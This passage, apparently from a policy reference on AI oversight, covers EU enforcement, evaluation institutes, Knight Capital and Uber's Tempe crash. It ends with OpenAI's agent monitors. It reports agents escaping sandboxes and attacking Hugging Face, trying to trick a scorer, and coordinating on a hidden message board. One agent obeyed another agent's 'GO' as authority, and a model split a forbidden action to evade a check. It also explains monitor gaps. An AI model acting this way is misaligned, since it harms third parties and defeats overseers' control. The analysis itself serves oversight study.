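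The AI Office supervises some AI systems as well as models, and its procedural rules for cases involving those systems were still a draft in November. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, responded in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It supported the draft's safeguards for access to case files and its limitation periods, which set how long the Commission has to act on a violation. But it wanted more equal treatment over procedural time limits and better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. An office this small needs those people, and they may stay silent if they expect the company they report on to find out who they are.

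### A count of rules and regulators in twenty jurisdictions

The AI Office's legal powers are unusual. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They left out the United States and China because they wanted to study places that must govern models built elsewhere.

Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They took the rules from the original legal texts and recorded who had to do what and the consequences of not complying. If a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Anthropic's model Claude helped extract most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against its source. Outside experts reviewed the findings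 for every jurisdiction.

The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills:

| What they counted | Total | How many have legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on all four subjects | 382 | 85 (22%) are in binding law |
| Provisions on evaluating AI | 136 | 6 are in binding law |
| Public bodies with a role in governing AI | 144 | 48% have enforcement powers |
| Bodies created specifically for AI | 31 | 4 have enforcement powers |
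| Jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI | 11 | 1, the EU, has a body that can act on its findings |

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, while the EU and Brazil together had more than half of all such provisions. Only the EU and South Korea legally required makers of general-purpose models to evaluate them.

Most of the bodies with enforcement powers are older ministries and regulators that later took on AI. The four newer ones are the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. None of the national safety or evaluation institutes has enforcement powers. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 let a company or agency assess itself, and only 30 provide for an independent assessor. Most of the rules that name a safety test do not say what result counts as a failure, so even a regulator with strong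 powers would struggle to prove a violation.

The study covers what the rules say, not how people follow them. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it has no legal force. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Counting laws therefore understates how much influence some of these governments have. But that influence is mostly over organisations that use AI. A central bank can tell a bank how to use a chatbot, but it has no authority over the American company that trained the model.

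The comparison also favours the EU somewhat, because the researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act and recorded each body's legal powers without checking whether it had the staff to use them. The AI Office therefore stands out in their data despite its small team.

### Institutes that test by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise but no legal powers. It tests what AI models can do, tries to get past their safeguards, and measures how much they add to what a person could already achieve. During ten evaluation runs, it recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. No statute gives the institute its role. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change a model because of what it finds.

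The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let it test major new models before and after release but did not give it power to stop a release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

METR, a private organisation, has even less authority, but it has sometimes had remarkable access. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it extensive confidential information. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done.

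After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. METR called for independent researchers to lead or review all investigations of the most serious incidents. It wanted them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Investigators currently need the company's agreement for each of these. According to a study cited by Schwab and colleagues, outside evaluators report that their access varies and that they often get days of access when they need weeks.

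### Do evaluators see more because they cannot punish?

METR's access suggests an argument against giving evaluators more power, since companies might then share less with them. A company that shares an embarrassing test result with METR risks criticism, but sharing it with the AI Office may provide evidence for a fine. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer's right to overrule likewise gives those it oversees a reason to withhold information. India has designed its planned national database of AI incidents on this principle, so that anyone can report an incident without fearing a penalty.

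But an overseer without powers may get no access either. In the spring of 2026 the Commission could not yet punish model makers and had to rely on their goodwill, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered access to a new model, but Anthropic did not offer access to Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried European officials. Regnier said talks with the company had not reached that stage (KFGO). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that he later promised the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once the AI Office had its powers.

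The two companies responded differently to the same powerless overseer, but two cases are too few to settle the question. OpenAI presented its offer as part of a plan to work with European governments on cybersecurity, so it had something to gain. Companies may cooperate with METR for similar reasons, such as its technical skill and the credibility its approval brings.

The extended model from the start of this reference, in which an overseer's effect depends on E × q, allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of evaluator. Suppose a trusted evaluator without powers learns of 80% of a company's serious problems, and the company fixes 20% of those at the evaluator's request, so 16% of the problems are corrected. A regulator that the company distrusts might learn of only 30%. It corrects 24% if it can get 80% of those fixed, but only 15%, slightly less than the evaluator, if it gets half of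 them fixed. These percentages are invented, but the example shows that a regulator's powers make up for worse access only if it is willing to use them.

A law can also give investigators access to evidence without the power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can subpoena evidence but cannot fine an airline. A similar body for AI would not need a company's permission to investigate. Companies would have less reason to hide things from it than from a regulator, though its findings could still damage their reputations and prompt a regulator to act. METR advises the AI Office, which can fine AI companies. If companies become less open with METR as a result, the argument for denying evaluators the power to punish will look stronger.

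### Proposals in the United States

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would go further than the EU's. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading AI companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

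The power to block training would let a regulator act much earlier than the AI Office can. Withdrawing a model from the market does nothing about harm that the developer's own agents cause before release. A training ban may also be easier to enforce than a withdrawal, because training a leading model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide. If the developer disobeyed, the government could order the data centre's owner to stop the work. But officials would have to judge a model's dangers before it existed, and they would sometimes block a harmless one.

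Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a more conventional regulator. Their bill, introduced on 24 September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to assess risks and set binding standards, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day. A single year-long violation would cost a company at most about $91 million, far less than the EU could fine a company with tens of billions in turnover, although penalties for several violations at once would add up. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

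A House draft would bar states for three years from regulating AI development but leave them free to regulate its use. If Congress passed that draft without the Schatz–Warner bill, some state rules would disappear and no federal regulator would replace them.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture means that an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it for its own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. The charge is plausible. A company as large as Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators much more easily than a start-up. A new agency would probably also recruit many of its experts from the companies it supervised, since few other people have worked on the most capable models.

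But a power to block training would first affect the companies training the most capable models, including Anthropic. It would barely affect start-ups if the law applied only above a high threshold of computing power. The plan could protect the public or the big companies, depending on its details. A law that required costly paperwork from every developer but let the largest ones choose their own evaluators would fit Sacks's description.

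The current voluntary system can be criticized on similar grounds, because companies decide who may test their models and for how long. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants left most violations of the smoke limit out of their reports. AI evaluators may well be more honest than those auditors, and many have published findings unfavorable to companies. But they too can lose access if they displease a company. Amodei's resident evaluators would be harder to capture if a public body chose and paid them, as the researchers did for the auditors in Gujarat.

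## Knight Capital and the Uber test car: warnings that stopped nothing

The AI Office and the safety institutes oversee companies that may have reasons to hide things from them. But nobody stood to gain from the harm at the American stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012 or in Uber's tests of a self-driving car in 2018. Each firm's computers registered signs of trouble beforehand, but nobody acted on them in time, and neither firm had set up its software to block the harm automatically.

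### How Knight switched on old code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took customers' "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges at high speed. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new scheme for small investors, and Knight had updated SMARS to take part. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, later traced the accident back nine years. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes these steps:

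1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. It reused a yes-or-no marker on orders that had once switched Power Peg on.
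4. In late July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
5. On 1 August seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders set off more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight lost over $460 million. The trades also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

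### Ninety-seven emails

At about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems began sending automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the accident by monitoring the emails. That is probably right, because the emails named the faulty function when fixing it would have cost very little.

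Once the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had a $2 million limit on this account, but exceeding it did not stop trading. The monitoring tool did not display the limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. SMARS kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

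Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. The staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market without first finding the cause, but Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. The rule required brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit, before they reached the market. An alarm that sounded after the trade could not satisfy this requirement. Each broker also had to review its controls regularly, and its chief executive had to certify each year that they complied.

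Knight had several controls, but most worked too early or too late. It checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, but it did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had gone in. Its main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened. Its price cap did not cover the 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Yet Knight already had an automatic shutdown that stopped some of one trading group's strategies from trading when losses passed a limit.

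Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule. They had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this wording was a drafting error.

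In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying most of the findings. It was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the $460 million Knight had already lost. A bigger fine might not have helped much, since the risk of such a loss was already a strong reason to install a block. Knight's managers did not respond to that risk because their reviews had missed it.

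### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates road accidents as well as air crashes, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

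| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
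| 1.2 | 43 | It predicts a collision that it can no longer steer around, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although its operators often encountered them and trained for them. Each time the system changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

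Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression". When only hard braking could prevent a collision, the system waited while it checked that the danger was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The operator therefore got an alarm only a fifth of a second before impact, too late to be of use.

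Besides the delay, Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that with this limit but no delay, the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

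That left the operator as the only reliable way to stop the car. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

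People are very bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and they get worse as the automation improves. The Uber car's operator had completed the same route 73 times. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second person in each car.

### When a false stop is worth its cost

Uber withheld hard braking because it feared that false alarms would trigger it. A sudden stop can itself cause an accident. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's report does not show how many of these followed a false alarm.

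Suppose the system raises n false alarms for every real emergency. Let c be the average cost of a false stop, M the cost of a missed emergency, and h the share of real emergencies that the operator handles without help. If automatic braking prevents every real collision, it is worth having when

n × c < (1 − h) × M

Take 500 false alarms for each real emergency, an average cost of $2,000 per false stop and a cost of $5 million for a missed emergency. The false stops then cost 500 × $2,000 = $1 million for each real emergency. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the operator:

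| Emergencies the operator handles (h) | Cost of relying on the operator | Cost of automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 80% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 66% | $1.7 million | $1 million |
| 0% | $5 million | $1 million |

If the operator is very attentive, it is better not to let the system brake. But an operator who looks down 34% of the time, and handles only the emergencies that begin while she is looking up, handles 66% of them (h = 66%). Automatic braking is then the better choice, even though 99.8% of the stops are false. A designer who assumes that h is 95% when it is actually 66% will therefore make the wrong choice, and could have found the mistake by watching the recordings.

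Designers can also make false stops less harmful. After the crash, Uber limited its test cars to 25 mph and gradually removed the delay. It reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, though this is weak evidence about what would happen at 45 mph.

The formula includes everyone's costs, but a company may count only its own. False stops delay its tests and annoy its passengers, while a pedestrian bears most of the harm from a missed emergency. A company that sets M at $500,000 because it expects to pay that much would reject automatic braking in every row of the table. Regulation can correct this by requiring automatic braking or making the company pay for the harm.

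The cost of false stops is a poor explanation for Knight's failure. If halting SMARS by mistake had cost $1 million in lost business (also an invented figure), Knight could have afforded 460 false halts to prevent one accident like that of 1 August. Knight bore most of the loss itself, and there is no sign that it had considered an automatic halt and rejected it. Companies deciding whether to pause AI agents automatically must make the same calculation, usually with much less information about how often their alarms are false.

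### Six recommendations

The NTSB can only recommend what should happen after a crash, and it made six recommendations after Tempe. The outcomes come from two of its web pages, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, which it updated in April 2026, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*:

| Recipient | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
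| Uber's self-driving unit | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought the unit |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to review testing plans | Closed in December 2020 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Require developers to submit safety self-assessments | "Open – Unacceptable Response" |
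| NHTSA | Evaluate those assessments | "Open – Unacceptable Response" |
| Arizona | Require developers to apply before testing, with a plan to manage risks | "Open – Await Response" |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate the applications | "Open – Await Response" |

Uber had made many changes before the NTSB issued its report in November 2019. It stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and let its own system brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe.

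The NTSB's investigators had told Uber about safety problems during the investigation, which may have encouraged these changes. But Uber had also commissioned an outside review, and Arizona's governor had suspended its tests in the state eight days after the crash, so it is hard to say how much the NTSB achieved by itself.

NHTSA, which sets safety standards for vehicles, was less receptive. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the law requires the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, to answer the NTSB in writing but not to do what it recommends. The NTSB (2019) asked for a reply within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied in time but declined to make the assessments compulsory. It argued that developers did not yet agree on how to evaluate such information, and that a voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to improve openness and safety. NHTSA asked the NTSB to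 classify this as an acceptable response, but the NTSB has not done so.

NHTSA had a reasonable point about measurement, since a regulator that can't tell a good safety plan from a bad one may approve dangerous tests. Federal agencies must also weigh the costs and benefits of safety regulations, which the NTSB need not do for its recommendations. But the lack of an agreed measure does not explain why NHTSA could not at least require every developer to submit a report. When the NTSB finished its investigation, only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

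Arizona's governor could stop a company's tests, but before the Tempe crash the state had not asked for the information needed to judge them. Uber did not have to submit an application because its cars always had an operator inside. Pennsylvania had less formal authority but did better. Its 2018 testing guidance, strongly influenced by the crash, made permits voluntary, yet all six developers testing there applied. State officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval.

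### US rules for automated cars in 2026

The United States still has no federal requirement that developers manage safety risks when they test automated cars on public roads, according to the NTSB's April 2026 update. Uber's system broke no federal standard when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, because carmakers did not have to install such braking. They will eventually have to, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a move to postpone the deadline.

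NHTSA can act once a vehicle proves dangerous, and it has investigated and recalled vehicles with automated driving technology (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But its standards mostly assume a human driver, and state rules vary widely. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a federal review of automated vehicles, which would again be voluntary. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

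Congress is considering a stronger duty to report. Smart Cities Dive describes a draft bill that would make manufacturers submit to NHTSA a "safety case", a structured argument that their system is safe. Manufacturers could certify it themselves, much as Knight's chief executive certified the firm's controls. *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reports that a House panel voted 12 to 11 in February to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set national rules and override some state ones. In May another House committee approved a transport bill with rules for automated commercial vehicles. In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought it uncertain whether the broader legislation would pass.

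The Department of Transportation has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. That makes sense for a car that never needs a human driver, but if nobody on board can brake, h is close to zero unless someone can stop the car remotely. The case for letting the software brake hard is then much stronger.

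## Monitors of AI agents at OpenAI: from reporting an action to stopping it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through steps it chooses itself, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web. It can do much more than Knight Capital's program, which could only trade shares, or Uber's, which could only drive a car, and it may work for hours or days without human direction. Companies therefore use other AI models to monitor agents. A monitor reads the agent's record, including its instructions, its commands and their results, and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and looks for signs that the agent is doing something it should not.

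In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, for days before anyone at OpenAI realised. This happened even though OpenAI seems to be in a strong position to oversee its agents. It owns both the models and the computers they run on, and it can inspect an agent's record or switch the agent off without its consent.

### Monitoring in March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the AI agents its staff used for programming. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, graded any suspicious behaviour by severity and passed the worrying cases to staff. It could flag what an agent had done but not block it. OpenAI said faster reviews might eventually allow checks before an agent acted.

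In five months the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real session had triggered an alert at the highest level. The monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, though employees report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed.

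The system covered more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, but OpenAI's monitoring of agents in training and in tests was much less complete.

### Three warnings before the attack

One of those tests, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives this sequence:

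| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who knew | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | Training continues |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the research network | On-call response staff | The evaluation continues |
| 4–5 July | An internal service fails, and an alert follows | Incident responders and their leaders | They repair the service, and evaluations restart on 7 July |
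| 8–13 July | None recorded | Nobody at OpenAI | None |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual account activity | Incident responders | They begin stopping the runs after five and a half hours |

In May, agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another on OpenAI's internal service for installing software. OpenAI's report does not identify the team that noticed this or explain why nobody stopped the training runs. Stopping them might have had a lasting benefit, because the model that later led the attack was among those OpenAI trained in May and June. Training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, and they did so more often as training went on.

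The on-call staff who investigated the alert of 27 June traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. They advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have thought the activity was normal for a test that asks agents to hack, where permitted and forbidden behaviour look so similar that an alarm is hard to interpret.

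A week later the agents overloaded the internal service, and it failed. Responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.

The evaluations had stopped for a time, but the responders had dealt mainly with a service fault, not with agents that kept escaping their limits. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board, which the on-call staff had identified eight days earlier. The leaders could presumably have kept the evaluations off, but they lacked the information that would have given them reason to.

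### The attack and the alert of 19 July

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and had set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were mostly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

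Some agents refused to take part. Another recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and paused, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. In its chain of thought, it called the message "authorization", although the other agent had no authority to give any.

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack, so nobody there stopped it. The monitors that read chains of thought covered most internal coding and many training runs, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that its improved monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

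More monitoring would not have solved the earlier problem either. People at OpenAI knew in late May and on 27 June that agents were misbehaving, and the runs continued. Similarly, the pollution board in Gujarat had records of many violations that it did not punish. Staff might have acted on another alert in July, but three earlier warnings had not led to a lasting stop.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

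At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool raised an alert while the agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, and had taken control of one of the underlying machines. The next day OpenAI compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this on 21 July.

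### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had a monitor that could interrupt an agent, but used it for a different model, much as Knight's automatic shutdown had not covered the program that ruined the firm. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before that announcement, describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had repeatedly ignored its limits. OpenAI withdrew staff access to the model, added a monitor that followed the whole session, and then restored limited access. If the monitor detects the model bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

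After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default for such alerts, whereas on 27 June staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

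The arrangements now differ in when the monitor acts and who makes the decision:

| What OpenAI monitors | When the review happens | What can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents, as of March 2026 | Within 30 minutes after the session | Nothing during the session; staff investigate afterwards |
| The long-running internal model | During the session | The monitor pauses it, and the user may resume |
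| Training and evaluations with tools, since August | During the run | Staff, after an alert |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in "auto-review" mode | Before actions that need special permission | A second model blocks the action or asks the user |

OpenAI is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly. The company eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a shutdown without any human decision. It has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were not entirely clear.

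The changes have raised computing costs and delayed training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running it. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when it says it restarted the run under new safety and security requirements.

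In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and extended this monitoring to all the model's tool use in its products. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. But Astra is less likely to write down incriminating thoughts, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect weaker detection, although Astra respected limits more often in OpenAI's other tests. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

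Mowshowitz argued on the blog thezvi that catching a model's escape attempts won't work for long if the model keeps making them, since a more capable model will find ways that its monitors do not expect. That is a fair criticism of relying on monitors alone, but OpenAI has also changed its training to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely or asking for help. It did this partly because its agents rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

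### The limits of stopping an agent

A system that meets both of OpenAI's 30-minute limits could still take an hour to stop an agent. That would often be quick enough. On 19 July, the secrets were read 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, according to OpenAI's timeline. But on 11 July, working credentials appeared on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them, only 26 minutes after the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data. Only a system that can block each step before the agent takes it, or an alert about an earlier event, could have prevented that.

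Checking steps one at a time can miss a harmful series in which each step looks acceptable. The long-running model once split up a forbidden action so that an automatic check did not recognise it. A monitor that follows the whole session is more likely to detect the purpose of the steps, but it may need to see several of them first.

Automatic stopping also interrupts harmless work, and as with Uber's braking, the right setting depends on how much harm false stops and missed events cause. At OpenAI's scale, a monitor that wrongly stopped one in every 1,000 harmless sessions would interrupt 20,000 out of 20 million over five months, or about 130 a day. OpenAI made the first version of its pausing monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. Letting users resume makes a false stop less disruptive, but users who have seen many false alarms may resume without checking.

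Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. OpenAI had told the long-running model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model also posted them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries in the same public contest cited it. This did little harm because the method was simply useful. A company can replace a stolen password, as Hugging Face did, but it cannot take back information that people have already read.

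On 19 July, a different model's agents regained administrator access using material that the earlier attack had left in OpenAI's own systems. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuild a whole cluster of computers. They reported shutting down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, but found another version still running six days later.

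Stopping an agent isn't always safe, either. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases and deleting the originals as it goes. If a monitor halts it halfway, neither database is complete, and the customers may be worse off than if the agent had finished. A stop can also be too broad. The long-running model once tried to clear some stuck programs with a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out. An automatic shutdown needs rules for which work it can safely interrupt and how to return the rest to a usable state. If an agent is attacking another company, though, stopping it immediately is almost certainly better, even if some work is lost.

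### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a human overseer can intervene or stop them, for example with a stop button that halts the system in a safe state. A button that stops the system with customer records half moved would arguably not be enough.

The EU has postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules, so it will not apply before December 2027. Even then it will not cover every agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are high-risk only if they serve certain purposes. These include serving as a safety component in some regulated products and being used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that decides who gets a university place would probably be high-risk,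 while an ordinary programming agent would not.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to agents, because people use agents to avoid supervising each step. A stop button helps only if someone is watching or a monitor alerts them in time. Article 14 would not have changed the decision of 27 June, because OpenAI's staff could already stop the run and decided they didn't need to.

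The Act's separate rules for the most powerful models may also not have applied to the research model that did most of the hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI had never put that model on the market.

### California's lawsuit

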